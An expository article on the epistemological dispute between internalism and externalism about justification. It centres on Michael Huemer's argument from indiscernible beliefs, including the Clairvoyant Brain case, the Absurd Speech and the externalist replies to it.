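# Internalism about Justification and the Argument from Indiscernible Beliefs

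## What do internalists and externalists about justification disagree about?

Internalism and externalism are opposing views in epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, about what makes a belief justified. A belief is justified when it is proper to hold with regard to truth, rather than comfort or advantage. Internalists think that a belief's justification depends only on factors internal to the believer, such as her mental states or what she can be aware of. Externalists think that outside factors can matter too, most often the actual reliability of the way she formed the belief. The dispute took its present form in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2006, the American philosopher Michael Huemer published an argument for internalism called the argument from indiscernible beliefs, which uses pairs of beliefs that seem equally good to the person who holds them.

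Such pairs of beliefs can arise in everyday life. Clara, sitting in a café, sees a man by the door and recognises him as a neighbour from her old street. She also recognises the voice of a woman reading a story on the radio as that of an actress she likes. Both recognitions are immediate, and she is equally sure of each. In fact Clara is very good at recognising faces but gets most voices wrong, and she doesn't know this because nobody has ever had occasion to correct her. This time she happens to be right about both. Internalists will be inclined to say that her two beliefs are equally well justified, since nothing from Clara's perspective distinguishes them. Many externalists will say that her belief about the actress is less well justified, because only her belief about the neighbour comes from a reliable source.

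### Justified, true and known

Both beliefs are true, but that does not settle the matter, because a superstitious belief can turn out true without being justified. A false belief can also be justified, and externalists can agree with internalists about this. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman 1979), the founding paper of the leading externalist theory, allows that a way of forming beliefs may justify them even if it sometimes produces false ones.

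Justification is also not enough for knowledge, even when the belief is true. Philosophers long analysed knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* gives a typical one. Smith sees his colleague Jones drive a Ford to work every day and hears him talk about how much he enjoys owning it, so Smith concludes that someone in the office owns a Ford. Jones is only pretending to own the car, but another colleague, Brown, does own a Ford, and Smith has no idea of this. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but most people deny that he knows.

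A further distinction lies inside justification itself. Mike Ditka, the American football coach, may have excellent reasons to think that the Chicago Bears will win the Super Bowl, and yet believe it out of wishful thinking. He then has *propositional* justification, which is a matter of having good grounds to believe something, whether or not one believes it. He lacks *doxastic* justification, which requires actually believing it on those grounds. ("Doxastic" means "having to do with belief".)

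The distinction matters because believing something on certain grounds seems to involve a causal link between the grounds and the belief, and people often cannot tell by reflection what causes their beliefs. Internalists therefore usually confine their thesis to propositional justification. Goldman instead starts by explaining what makes an actual belief justified, and then derives from that what a person would be justified in believing. So the two sides can seem to disagree when they are partly describing different things. Clara's case avoids this confusion because she bases each belief on the matching recognition, so any difference in justification between her beliefs does not come from her ignoring good grounds she has.

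### Appearances and defeaters

In both cases, Clara has an *appearance*, or seeming, which is a mental state in which something seems to be so. Huemer (2006), in *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition*, counts sensory experiences, memory experiences, introspective appearances and intuitions as appearances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* gives an example of each: there seems to be a squirrel outside the window, one seems to remember one's last meal, one seems to be slightly thirsty, and it seems that nothing completely blue can at the same time be red.

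Appearances are distinct from beliefs. A straight stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight. A man may also believe in life after death because he wants it to be true, though it does not seem true to him.

A *defeater* is something that removes justification, and there are two kinds. A rebutting defeater counts directly against a belief, as when someone who believes the stick is bent feels it and finds it straight. An undercutting defeater removes the belief's support without showing that the belief is false. If someone learns that a red lamp is shining on a red-looking object, the object may still be red, but its look is no longer a good guide to its colour. Clara would have a rebutting defeater if the radio announcer named a different reader, and an undercutting one if a friend showed her a list of the voices she had got wrong. In the story she has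 neither. She has a bad record but doesn't know it, and much of the dispute between internalists and externalists is about whether a fact of that sort can count against her belief.

### From knowledge to justification

The dispute began over knowledge. Hilary Kornblith, in a short history reproduced on the Information Philosopher's *Hilary Kornblith* page, traces the word "externalism" to David Armstrong's *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973). Armstrong used it for theories on which a true belief amounts to knowledge, without any supporting argument, because some "natural relation" connects it with the fact that makes it true. The model was a thermometer, whose reading follows the temperature by a law of nature. According to Oliveira's *Externalism About Knowledge*, these early externalists mostly thought that knowledge didn't require justification. In 1979 Goldman kept justification as a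 requirement on knowledge and explained it in terms of reliability. Laurence BonJour (1980) attacked the whole approach in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge*, which treats externalism as one attempt to stop a regress in which each justified belief needs another justified belief to support it. His best-known objection is the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one. BonJour thought that externalists had broken with the tradition outright. In a passage from his 1985 book, quoted in Hauptli's (2013) *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, he remarks that Descartes would have been "quite unimpressed" to hear that reliable causes justified his beliefs about the external world, whether or not he had any reason to think them reliable.

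BonJour's critique forced philosophers to distinguish some questions that earlier writers had conflated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* lists them: whether knowledge requires any purely internal condition, whether it requires justification, and whether justification is itself purely internal. A person can answer these independently. For example, someone who holds that knowledge does not require justification can consistently be an externalist about knowledge and an internalist about justification.

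An internalist about justification can easily be an externalist about knowledge. Suppose two people look out of their windows and seem to see snow falling, but one of them is watching flakes from a film crew's machine. Only the other can know that it is snowing, even if the two are alike inwardly. Few internalists would deny this, since knowledge requires truth, and whether it is snowing doesn't depend on the person looking. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether the two are equally *justified*, and the argument from indiscernible beliefs is only about justification.

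### Five ways of drawing the line

Internalists and externalists agree that certain conditions make a justified belief justified. For Huemer, a condition *confers* justification if it belongs to a set of conditions that together guarantee that a person is justified in believing something, and that would not guarantee this if any of them were left out. Goldman, an externalist, likewise assumes that there must be processes or properties that confer justification, but he leaves open whether the believer can name them.

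Philosophers call this kind of dependence *supervenience*. One thing supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The total of a restaurant bill supervenes on the prices of the items: the total cannot change unless a price does, although two prices can change without changing the total. Internalists hold that justification supervenes on the internal. In the version that Feldman and Conee (2001) state in *Internalism Defended*, if two possible people are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for them to the same extent. Externalists deny that justification supervenes on the internal. A common test case compares an ordinary person with a mental duplicate whom a demon deceives.

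But what is internal? Huemer lists five accounts. On each of them, internalism is a claim about *all* the conditions that confer justification.

- The internal state account: all of them are internal to the subject's mind, or supervene on her mental states.
- The actual awareness account: the subject must be aware of all of them.
- The potential awareness account: she must be able to be aware of all of them, whether or not she is.
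- The introspectability account: she must be able to be aware of all of them by introspection, that is, by attending to her own mind.
- The appearance account: all of them supervene on how things seem to her.

Externalism, on any of the five, is the claim that at least some of the conditions may fail the test.

Other writers mostly work with two labels. *Mentalism* corresponds to the internal state account, and Feldman and Conee defend it. *Accessibilism* covers the accounts that turn on awareness. Feldman and Conee suspect that philosophers seldom kept the two apart because they assumed that people have special access to their own minds and to nothing else. That assumption is open to doubt, since there may be mental states that a person cannot detect in herself. Feldman and Conee also concede that "internalism" is a recent technical term and that any definition of it is to some extent stipulative.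 (Philosophers of mind use it differently again. For them the acidity of a person's blood may count as internal, because it is inside the body, while for epistemologists it is external, because she has no access to it by reflection.)

Accounts that appeal to awareness need more explanation than they first seem to. Clara *could* become aware of how bad she is with voices by keeping score for a month. Does that make her unreliability something she can be aware of in the relevant sense? Accessibilists generally answer that they mean access by reflection, but they still have to say whether the access must be immediate or may take time. Accounts that require actual awareness face a worse difficulty, which Huemer takes from Richard Fumerton and William Alston. If being aware of a condition involves a justified belief that the condition holds, then every justified belief requires a further justified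 belief about what justifies it, and that one requires another, without end.

### Reliabilism and phenomenal conservatism

*Reliabilism*, the leading externalist theory, holds that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it. Goldman arrived at this view by noticing that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often produce false beliefs, while good ones, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning, produce mostly true ones. He pointed out that the view also explains why justification comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat thirty yards away is better justified in believing that it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpses it from far off, and beliefs formed from a good look are wrong less often.

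Reliability alone turned out not to be enough. Goldman imagines a man, Jones, whose parents tell him, falsely but with every sign of authority, that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken. Jones goes on trusting those memories, which are in fact accurate. His beliefs come from a reliable process, and yet they do not seem justified. So Goldman added a proviso about what other reliable processes available to the believer would have led him to think. The version that Huemer discusses, a simplification of a later statement of Goldman's, has three parts. A person is justified in believing something if:

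1. she formed the belief by a reliable method;
2. she has no beliefs that support its denial or suggest that the method was unreliable;
3. no other reliable method available to her would have led her to believe the opposite.

These are sufficient conditions, so the principle leaves room for other routes to justification.

Clara's belief about the neighbour meets all three conditions. Her belief about the actress fails the first, so it is unjustified unless something else justifies it. This treats recognising faces and recognising voices as separate methods. If we group them together as "recognising people", the two beliefs come from the same method, with the same success rate. Goldman saw this problem in 1979 and admitted that he had no precise rule for how broadly to describe a process.

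Huemer's own theory, *phenomenal conservatism*, is on the internalist side. It holds that if something seems true to a person, then, in the absence of defeaters, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it. A weak or wavering appearance may give less than full justification. Doxastic conservatism, a different and less popular view, holds that the belief itself provides justification, so merely coming to believe something counts in its favour. Phenomenal conservatism implies that Clara has some justification for each belief. Concluding that the two are *equally* justified requires the further claim that only how things seem to her affects her justification, which is internalism on the appearance account.

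Reliabilism is externalist on all five accounts. The reliability of Clara's ear does not supervene on her mental states. She is not aware of whether her ear is reliable, a believer may be unable to find this out, and introspection will hardly ever reveal it. Everything could seem to her just as it does now if her ear were excellent.

Phenomenal conservatism easily counts as internalist on four accounts. When it seems to Clara that the actress is reading, that appearance is a mental state she can notice by introspection, and it supervenes on how things seem to her. Its status on the actual awareness account is less clear, because a person might have an appearance without forming any thought about having it. Huemer replies that she might equally fail to notice her beliefs and experiences, so the account would leave internalists with almost nothing that could justify a belief. He counts this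 against the account. The clause about defeaters is internal too if defeaters consist of further beliefs and appearances, but it would introduce an external condition if the mere fact that Clara is bad with voices could be a defeater.

Huemer's version of reliabilism includes an internal condition, because its second part concerns what the believer herself believes. It is still externalist, since internalism is a claim about all the conditions that confer justification, and a single external one is enough to make a theory externalist. Alston called his own mixed view "an internalist externalism", and many virtue epistemologists, who explain justification by the believer's intellectual abilities, require both reliability and something more subjective. On the definitions above, all of them are externalists. A "pure" externalist, who allows no internal conditions, holds a much stronger view,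 and an objection to that view need not apply to the others. Externalists can agree that it matters a great deal how the voice on the radio strikes Clara, and that a good reason to distrust her ear would undo her justification, as long as they think the quality of her ear matters too.

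## How does the argument from indiscernible beliefs work?

Huemer argues against any theory that gives an external factor a role in justification, even a small role alongside internal factors. He describes a person with two possible beliefs that differ in the external factor but seem equally good to her. The theory implies that only one of them is justified. Huemer then asks what it would be like for her to follow the theory, believing one and declining to believe the other.

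### The recipe

In *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition*, Huemer starts with an external factor, E, and a condition, C, that guarantees justification. E is an indispensable part of C. In the version of reliabilism he discusses, E is the reliability of the method behind the belief. C adds the two further requirements, about the person's other beliefs and the other reliable methods available to her. Huemer thinks it very likely that there could then be a person and two propositions, p and q, that meet four conditions:

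- (i) p has E for this person, and q lacks it.
- (ii) Both p and q meet every other part of C.
- (iii) Neither meets any other condition that would be enough for justification.
- (iv) It seems to her that she is in the same epistemic position towards both, and she has no reason to suspect that either is more justified, or more likely to be true, than the other.

Conditions (i) to (iii) are like the controls in an experiment. If q also failed to meet C in some other way, or were justified in a way unrelated to C, we could learn nothing about E from the case. Condition (iv) ensures that the difference in E does not affect how things seem to her.

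A reliabilist might object to condition (iii). Reliabilism as Huemer states it allows other sources of justification, perhaps even phenomenal conservatism, so the belief that lacks reliability might still be justified. Huemer answers in a note that a reliabilist must think reliability is at least sometimes the only thing that makes a belief justified. Otherwise reliability would never be needed to explain why a belief is justified, and there would be little point in holding the theory.

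### The Clairvoyant Brain

Huemer's own case is about Susan, a brain floating in a tank (a "brain in a vat") that has the experiences of an ordinary person although nothing around it matches them. Susan forms beliefs through apparent sense perception, which is entirely unreliable, and through clairvoyance, which is real and highly reliable. The two seem equally reliable to her, the beliefs she gets from each seem equally well justified, and she has no reason to doubt any of this. One day she seems to see a dog in front of her, and through clairvoyance she also seems to be aware of a purple unicorn grazing in a field. There is no dog, but the unicorn exists and she is accurately detecting it.

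Huemer gives no figures, but invented ones make it easier to see what reliabilism implies. Suppose that 95 out of every 100 beliefs Susan gets from clairvoyance are true, and none of those she gets from her senses are. If asked, she would guess that 90 out of 100 were true for each source.

| | Unicorn | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Clairvoyance | Sense perception |
| Actual success rate (invented) | 95 in 100 | 0 in 100 |
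| Success rate as it seems to Susan (invented) | 90 in 100 | 90 in 100 |
| Contrary beliefs she holds | None | None |
| Other reliable methods that would have led her to believe the opposite | None | None |
| Justified, according to reliabilism | Yes | No |

The "None" in the dog column of the second-last row requires that Susan's clairvoyance not reach the space in front of her. If it did, she might discover that there was no dog, and her belief in the dog would then fail for a second reason. Huemer stipulates that she has no other reliable method that would cast doubt on the presence of either animal.

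The two beliefs differ in their actual success rates, which Susan is unaware of. If the two numbers were swapped, reliabilism would imply that she is justified in believing in the dog and not in the unicorn, although everything would seem the same to her. The numbers need not be so extreme. If her senses were right 60 times in 100, a reliabilist who sets the bar at 80 would still call the dog belief unjustified, and one who treats justification as a matter of degree would call it less justified than the unicorn belief. Even if a real dog happened to be beside the vat, reliabilism would not count her dog belief as any more justified, because her senses would be no more reliable.

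Goldman seems to accept this sort of verdict. Huemer cites a 1992 book in which Goldman says that the beliefs of people deceived by a demon are unjustified, though he allows that they are justified in a "weak" sense.

### The Absurd Speech

If Susan has adequate justification for believing in the unicorn and none for believing in the dog, it seems that she may rationally believe in the unicorn and not in the dog. Suppose she does so, and explains herself to someone in her virtual world. She says that she seems to be aware of both a unicorn and a dog, and that the two experiences seem equally reliable to her and alike in every respect that matters to whether she should trust them. She adds that she believes in the unicorn and not in the dog, though she has no reason to think the unicorn experience is more likely to be accurate. She says she just accepts the content of one experience and not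 the other, for no apparent reason.

Huemer calls remarks of this form the Absurd Speech. He argues that if reliabilism is true, the speech could describe a rational state of mind, but that it plainly does not.

Some sentences, such as "I am not speaking," are absurd to say aloud but sensible to think. Huemer denies that the Absurd Speech is one of them, because it would be a sign of irrationality for Susan even to think it to herself. The problem lies in her attitudes. He explains this by claiming that rational people who reflect on what they believe and doubt should be able to approve of those attitudes as justified, or at least should not be in a position where reflection would lead them to disapprove. Susan cannot meet even the weaker demand, because trusting the unicorn experience and distrusting the dog experience must look arbitrary from her own point of view.

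Huemer's argument needs only one possible case in which Susan rationally and correctly reports how things seem to her and what she believes. An externalist may suspect that giving her such a clear view of her own mind assumes internalism from the start, but the argument doesn't require that people always know their own mental states. Externalists have no reason to rule out Susan's case, since they can say that she has a reliable introspective mechanism, just as they say that she has reliable clairvoyance.

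### Why Huemer revised the speech

An externalist can challenge Susan's claim, in the first version of the speech, that she *has* no reason to think the unicorn experience more likely to be accurate. On an externalist view, she may have such a reason without knowing it. The reason might be the fact that her clairvoyance is reliable and her senses are not. Or the unicorn experience might be a reason to believe in the unicorn, while the dog experience is no reason to believe in the dog. In either case, her claim would be false.

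Huemer first answers that this doesn't help much. Even if the sentence were false, Susan would be justified in saying it, and justified in her attitudes towards the two animals, which is still hard to accept. He then revises the sentence so that Susan says she doesn't *seem* to have any reason to think the unicorn experience more accurate. That is true even if she has a hidden reason, because a hidden reason is one that she doesn't seem to have. The rest of the speech is about how things seem to her and what she believes, so reliabilists must now regard all of it as both true and justified. Huemer thinks that the speech still could not accurately report a rational state of mind.

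Clara, who recognises a neighbour's face and an actress's voice, could face the same difficulty. If she said she had no reason to trust her ear less than her eye, a friend who knew how often she gets voices wrong might correct her. The friend would have nothing to correct if Clara said only that she didn't seem to have such a reason.

### Alike in all epistemically relevant respects

Susan's speech would be reasonable if she could point to some difference that made one experience more trustworthy than the other, so the case has to exclude such differences. Since one experience is of a dog and the other of a unicorn, Huemer requires only that they seem alike "in all epistemically relevant respects". He counts as relevant how clear and firm an appearance is, how well it coheres with the person's other appearances, and whether she has second-order appearances about it, such as an appearance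 that it is reliable. He doesn't count the difference in content. Nobody could plausibly maintain that Susan is more justified in trusting one experience merely because it is of a unicorn.

Content can still matter indirectly, through its coherence with a person's other beliefs. An ordinary person who seemed to see a purple unicorn would be right to hesitate, because this would conflict with most of what she believes about animals. Huemer therefore adds in a note that purple unicorns seem no sillier to Susan than dogs do, and that she has no more reason to be suspicious of them. Readers who resist the unicorn example may be relying on knowledge that Susan lacks.

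Small changes can spoil a case of this kind. If Clara had only glimpsed her neighbour through a steamed-up window, or suspected that she often misidentified voices, the two recognitions would no longer seem equally good to her. She could then accept one, doubt the other, and explain why without sounding absurd.

An externalist might protest that actual reliability is itself an epistemically relevant respect, and that the two experiences differ in it. This is no objection to the case, because Huemer's requirement is about how things seem. The two experiences *seem* alike in reliability, whatever the truth is. (It is a further question whether "seem alike" means that Susan notices no difference between her appearances or that there is none to notice.)

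### From two believers to one

The same kind of case also challenges externalist theories other than reliabilism. Some externalists think that actually perceiving an object gives a person better reasons than a hallucination could, however similar the two may be for her. Suppose a man sees what look like two lemons on a table. The left one is real and the right one is a perfect hologram. On a theory that requires perceiving an actual lemon, he is justified in believing that there is a lemon on the left, but not that there is one on the right. He could say that the two lemons look equally real to him and that he believes only in the left one, for no apparent reason.

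Huemer thinks that all externalist theories apparently allow such cases, whichever of his five accounts of the dispute we use. A factor outside the person's mind, or one that she is unaware of or cannot be aware of, does not have to affect how anything seems to her. On the appearance account, externalism is more or less the view that such cases are possible.

However, the argument has a gap. To deny that justification supervenes on the internal, externalists need only two possible believers to whom everything seems relevantly the same, one justified in believing p and the other not justified in believing q. If these are two different people, neither can give the Absurd Speech, because neither has both attitudes. Huemer acknowledges this in a note and replies that virtually any view that allows two such people will also allow a case in which they are the same person.

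Reliability is a property of methods, and one person uses many methods. So if there can be a man who is good at recognizing voices and a woman who is bad at it, there can also be one person, Clara, who is good at recognizing faces and bad at recognizing voices.

The step is less obvious when the outside factor covers a person's whole situation. For example, a theory might count perceptual beliefs as justified only if the believer is not the victim of wholesale deception. All of her perceptual beliefs at a given moment will then have or lack this factor together, but her beliefs can still differ over time. Suppose Susan had a normal body until last night, when somebody moved her brain into a vat without her noticing. She remembers seeing a dog in the garden on Monday, and today she seems to see a cat there. The theory implies that her belief on Monday was justified and that a belief today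 that the cat is there would not be. She could say that the two sightings seem equally trustworthy, that she was right to believe the dog was there, and that she is declining to believe the cat is there. Huemer also compares one day with the next when he extends the argument to pains and emotions. An externalist could block the step only by holding that the factor never varies within a single life, and this is true of few of the usual candidates.

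### The argument in steps

Huemer doesn't number his premises, but the argument can take this form:

1. Suppose that some factor E, which need not affect how things seem, helps to make beliefs justified.
2. Then there could be a person to whom p and q seem alike in all epistemically relevant respects, although p has E, q lacks it, and nothing else makes a difference to their justification.
3. This person would be justified in believing p and not justified in believing q.
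4. If someone is justified in believing p and not justified in believing q, she may rationally believe p while withholding belief in q.
5. The person could also recognise and correctly report her own state of mind while remaining rational.
6. So the Absurd Speech could be a true report of a rational state of mind.
7. The Absurd Speech could not be a true report of a rational state of mind.
8. So there is no such factor E.

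The recipe supports step 2, and step 3 follows from applying the externalist theory to the case. Step 5 requires only one possible person with ordinary self-knowledge. Many externalists will also find step 7 hard to deny. The argument's success therefore depends mainly on step 4, the premise that connects justification with what a person may rationally believe.

Steps 1 to 3 are about justification and step 7 is about rationality, so the argument needs step 4 to link them. Without that link, an externalist can agree that Susan would be irrational to believe in the unicorn and not the dog, and still hold that only her belief in the unicorn is justified. Some externalists take this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several reliabilists, including Goldman, do not offer their accounts of justification as accounts of rationality.

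Huemer offers little argument for step 4, which he introduces with the words "it seems". His wording covers both the claim that a person in this position rationally *should* believe p and refrain from believing q, and the weaker claim that she *may*. He needs only the weaker claim, which sounds right when she can see the difference in justification. For example, a doctor with strong evidence for one diagnosis and none for another may accept the first and refrain from accepting the second.

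What someone ought to do is less clear when the relevant difference is hidden. Suppose a patient has two identical-looking pills, and the left-hand one will cure her while the other will do nothing. In one sense she ought to take the left-hand pill, because it is the cure. But since she can't tell the pills apart, it would be odd for her to insist on that one and refuse the other. Internalists think that calling a belief justified is like calling it sensible to take a pill, given what the patient has to go on. Many externalists think that it is more like calling the pill the right one. On their view, step 4 conflates the two.

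The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links Huemer's intuition to the idea that justification should be able to guide a believer. This would explain why step 4 appeals to internalists, because if justification is supposed to guide Susan, it should make a difference she can respond to. Many philosophers reply that a person can be under a requirement without being in a position to know it. For example, a rule against going to bed angry applies to a man who doesn't realise he is angry.

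### Two later versions

Huemer has since restated the argument without Susan, in his entry on phenomenal conservatism in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He takes any external factor E and two propositions, P and Q, which appear equally true, equally justified and equally supported by reliable processes. He doesn't list the four conditions, so the reader has to assume that nothing else separates P from Q. He also explains the irrationality slightly differently, writing that someone who believed P and refused to believe Q could have "no coherent understanding" of what she was doing. This version emphasizes how her attitudes fit with her own view of them, and Huemer calls it an internal coherence argument. He concludes first that justification depends on internal mental states and then, as a further step, that it depends on appearances in particular.

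*Evidence Is Seemings*, Huemer's condensed version of a chapter he contributed to a debate volume in 2024, gives a more direct argument. Huemer claims that only appearances affect whether beliefs are justified, and supposes for the sake of argument that some other factor E does too. E no longer has to be external in any of the usual senses. It could be a mental state, as long as it is independent of how things seem. If the argument works, it therefore leads directly to internalism on the appearance account, which the 2006 paper reaches only after further cases.

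The two versions also differ on defeaters. In the 2006 version, Susan in fact has no beliefs or other reliable methods that would cast doubt on either animal. In the debate version, P and Q *seem* equally free from defeaters, but Huemer doesn't add that they are. A reader who thinks a person can have defeaters they haven't noticed will want to restore that condition.

The speech is also shorter. After saying that P and Q seem equally good in every relevant way, the speaker ends with, "Nevertheless, I just believe P and don't believe Q, for no apparent reason." Neither later speaker claims to *have* no reason, so the objection that led Huemer to revise the original speech doesn't apply to them.

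### What equal justification leaves open

If the argument succeeds, Susan's two beliefs are on a par, but it doesn't follow that either is justified. Perhaps both are, and she may believe in the dog as well as the unicorn, or perhaps neither is, and she should suspend judgement about both. A sceptic who thinks that nobody is justified in believing anything about the world outside her own mind can accept every step of the argument, since on that view neither belief is justified.

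BonJour judges that the clairvoyant belief of Norman, who is reliable but has no evidence that he is clairvoyant, is unjustified. If we say the same about Susan's belief in the unicorn, then, by parity, her belief in the dog is unjustified too. Huemer points out that this is a problem for internalists who think clairvoyant beliefs are unjustified when the believer has no grounds for thinking them reliable or unreliable, but perceptual beliefs are justified in the same circumstances. Applied to Susan, their view leads to an Absurd Speech in reverse, in which she believes in the dog but not the unicorn, for no apparent reason. So an internalist who agrees with BonJour about Norman has to either require evidence of reliability for perception too, or find a difference between perception and clairvoyance that would be apparent to the believer.

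Norman may differ from Susan, however. BonJour says only that Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York City, whereas Susan has a clairvoyant *experience* in which the unicorn seems real. Phenomenal conservatives can say that both of Susan's beliefs have some justification because both rest on appearances. They can add that, for most actual people who had clairvoyant experiences, background knowledge would largely defeat the justification for trusting them.

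To show that Susan's beliefs are both justified, an internalist needs a further argument. In *Evidence Is Seemings*, Huemer argues that a brain in a vat with normal appearances surely isn't irrational all the time. Matthew McGrath gives another argument, which Luca Moretti endorses in a chapter on phenomenal conservatism. If something seems true to you, and you have no good evidence against it or against the appearance, you can believe it, disbelieve it or withhold judgement. Disbelief would be unreasonable without any evidence against the claim, and withholding would be unreasonable when it seems true and nothing counts against it, which leaves only belief. Chris Tucker objects that this may show only that belief is the one attitude that wouldn't clash with how things seem to you, and you can avoid such a clash without having any justification.

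## Can an externalist explain why treating the two beliefs differently is irrational?

Some externalists are content to defend Susan's speech. Others agree that she could not rationally believe in the unicorn, decline to believe in the dog, and admit that she sees no relevant difference between them. If they still think that only the unicorn belief is justified, they need to explain why she may not treat the two beliefs differently on that basis. The most familiar explanation is that something in her situation defeats her justification.

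### Does Susan have a defeater?

Many externalists require that a justified belief have no defeaters, as Goldman did when he added his proviso about Jones's childhood memories. But Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, objects that Goldman's proviso looks ad hoc and belongs to a different theory from reliabilism. Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, argue against making the absence of defeaters a requirement on knowledge.

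Even if we accept the condition, it is hard to see how it helps with Susan. Huemer's statement of reliabilism already includes such a condition, and he stipulates that Susan meets it for both animals. Her belief about the dog counts as unjustified only because her senses are in fact unreliable.

An externalist could try a more demanding condition, that Susan needs some positive reason to trust a source beyond its seeming reliable. She has no such reason for either her clairvoyance or her senses, so both beliefs fail the condition. Any defeater that shows up in how things seem to Susan will also affect both beliefs, since they are alike in that respect. A defeater that affected only the dog belief would have to be hidden from her. The bare fact that her senses are unreliable might count as one, but she would have no inkling of it and could give the speech exactly as before.

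A subtler reply is that the defeater is Susan's own attitude to the dog. Suppose she declines to believe in the dog because she judges the dog experience untrustworthy. She regards the unicorn experience as no better, so her judgement gives her a reason to distrust that one as well. Clara would be in the same position if she dismissed her recognition of the actress as a guess while admitting that she had recognised her neighbour in the same way. On this view, Susan's belief in the unicorn was justified until she judged the dog experience untrustworthy.

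However, Susan makes no such judgement in the speech. She says only that she doesn't accept the dog experience, "for no apparent reason", not that it is untrustworthy. A person can fail to believe something without judging it untrustworthy, and then she has no negative judgement that could undermine her other beliefs. The externalist would have to claim that withholding belief for no reason is enough to undermine the belief in the unicorn. That is a claim about which attitudes a person may hold together.

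### Is only the combination at fault?

Huemer's own wording leaves room for an externalist to reply that the irrationality lies in the combination of attitudes. In *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition*, he objects to Susan's "combination of attitudes", and in his entry for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy he speaks of an irrational *set* of attitudes. A set of beliefs can be irrational even though some of them are better justified than others. Suppose a woman believes that the museum is closed on Mondays, that today is Monday, and that the museum is open today. A rule against inconsistent beliefs requires her to give up at least one of these, but it doesn't settle which. She may have excellent grounds for two of them and none for the third, so the inconsistency doesn't show that all three are equally justified.

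Perhaps there is a similar rule against believing one thing and declining to believe another when the two seem equally good. Susan breaks this rule, but could comply by believing in both animals or in neither. An externalist can accept the rule and add that how well justified each belief is depends partly on its source. This is an objection to step 4 of the numbered argument, which moves from "p is justified and q is not" to "she may rationally believe p while withholding belief in q".

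The comparison with inconsistency fails in an important way. If the woman drops the belief she has no grounds for, her remaining beliefs are consistent. If Susan does the equivalent, dropping her belief about the dog and keeping her belief about the unicorn, she ends up with the irrational combination. She breaks the rule by believing exactly what the externalist says she is justified in believing.

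An externalist might look for other cases in which each attitude is justified but holding them all is unreasonable. The preface paradox is a well-known candidate. Someone who writes a long guidebook may be justified in believing each statement in it, and also in believing, from experience of such books, that at least one of them is wrong. These beliefs cannot all be true. But philosophers who think that each is justified often think that the writer is quite reasonable to hold them all.

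There is a further difficulty if the rule about combinations is a requirement of the same kind as the requirement to believe only what is justified. The two together imply that Susan should not believe in the unicorn:

1. Susan ought not to believe in the dog.
2. Susan ought not to believe in the unicorn without also believing in the dog.
3. So Susan ought not to believe in the unicorn.

The first line comes from the externalist's theory and the second from the rule about combinations. The unreliability of Susan's senses now counts against her clairvoyance, and neither belief is justified. This gives the two beliefs a kind of parity, as Huemer wanted.

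It would still not establish internalism. There could be a second Susan to whom everything seems exactly as it does to the first, but whose senses are as reliable as her clairvoyance. She would be justified in believing in both animals. The two Susans would then differ in justification because of an external factor, even though no single person could rationally give the Absurd Speech. Huemer expects virtually any view on which two people can differ in this way to allow the same difference within one person. This view would be an exception, but a very unattractive one. If one of a person's sources were faulty and she had never noticed, every belief that seemed to her as good as the beliefs from that source would be unjustified. Clara, for example, would not be justified in identifying her neighbour by face, because she is bad at identifying people by voice.

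An externalist can avoid the third line by treating the first two as different kinds of requirement, one of justification and the other of rationality, though she would then have to defend that distinction. Alternatively, she can fault Susan's view that the two experiences are equally reliable. That view is false, and without it, treating them differently would not be irrational. But the speech is about how things *seem* to Susan. She can't stop the two experiences from seeming alike, any more than someone who knows that a stick in water is straight can stop it from looking bent.

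### Can externalists make use of seemings?

Huemer argues that Susan's attitudes would be irrational only if seemings affected what she was justified in believing, roughly as phenomenal conservatism implies. The externalist Michael Bergmann replied in 2013 that externalists can give seemings an important role too. Bergmann is a *proper functionalist*, which means he holds that a belief is justified only if it comes from mental faculties that are working as they should, are aimed at truth, and are reliable in the sort of environment for which they were "designed".

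On his account, a perceptual belief normally arises when a sensory experience produces a seeming, which then produces the belief. When someone closes her hand on a pebble, for example, a sensation of touch makes it seem to her that she is holding something hard, and so she believes it. Externalists can therefore accept that justified human perceptual beliefs rest on seemings.

Externalists need not accept that any seeming can justify a belief. Bergmann requires the seeming to be a fitting response to the experience that produces it. In his example, a smell gives a woman named Jill a seeming that doesn't fit it, and he denies that her resulting belief is justified. The mismatch is not a defeater in his sense, because a defeater takes away justification that a belief already had, and Jill's belief never had any. He also thinks that different responses could be fitting for different creatures,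 following Thomas Reid, who saw no reason why a smell or a sound might not have indicated hardness to us. Two creatures with the same experiences could then differ in what they are justified in believing.

So far this does not resolve the Absurd Speech, since one of Susan's seemings could be fitting and the other not without her noticing. But Bergmann also revises his account of justification so that a believer's faculties must function properly in response to *all* of her mental states. Susan's include the appearance that her two experiences are equally trustworthy, and her refusal to accept one of them. Properly functioning faculties would presumably not respond to these states by producing a belief in the unicorn alone. If so, the revised account implies that her belief in the unicorn, as she holds it in the speech, is unjustified. Had she simply believed in both animals, her unicorn belief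 could have been justified and her dog belief not.

This reply explains what is wrong with the speech without making justification depend on appearances alone. But Bergmann is concerned with doxastic justification, the justification of beliefs that someone actually holds, and Huemer can ask about Susan before she has made up her mind. If she then has propositional justification for the unicorn and not for the dog, it seems permissible for her to believe in the unicorn and not in the dog. Yet as soon as she does so, her belief is unjustified. This isn't contradictory, but it would be odd if a person could lose justification merely by relying on it and on nothing else.

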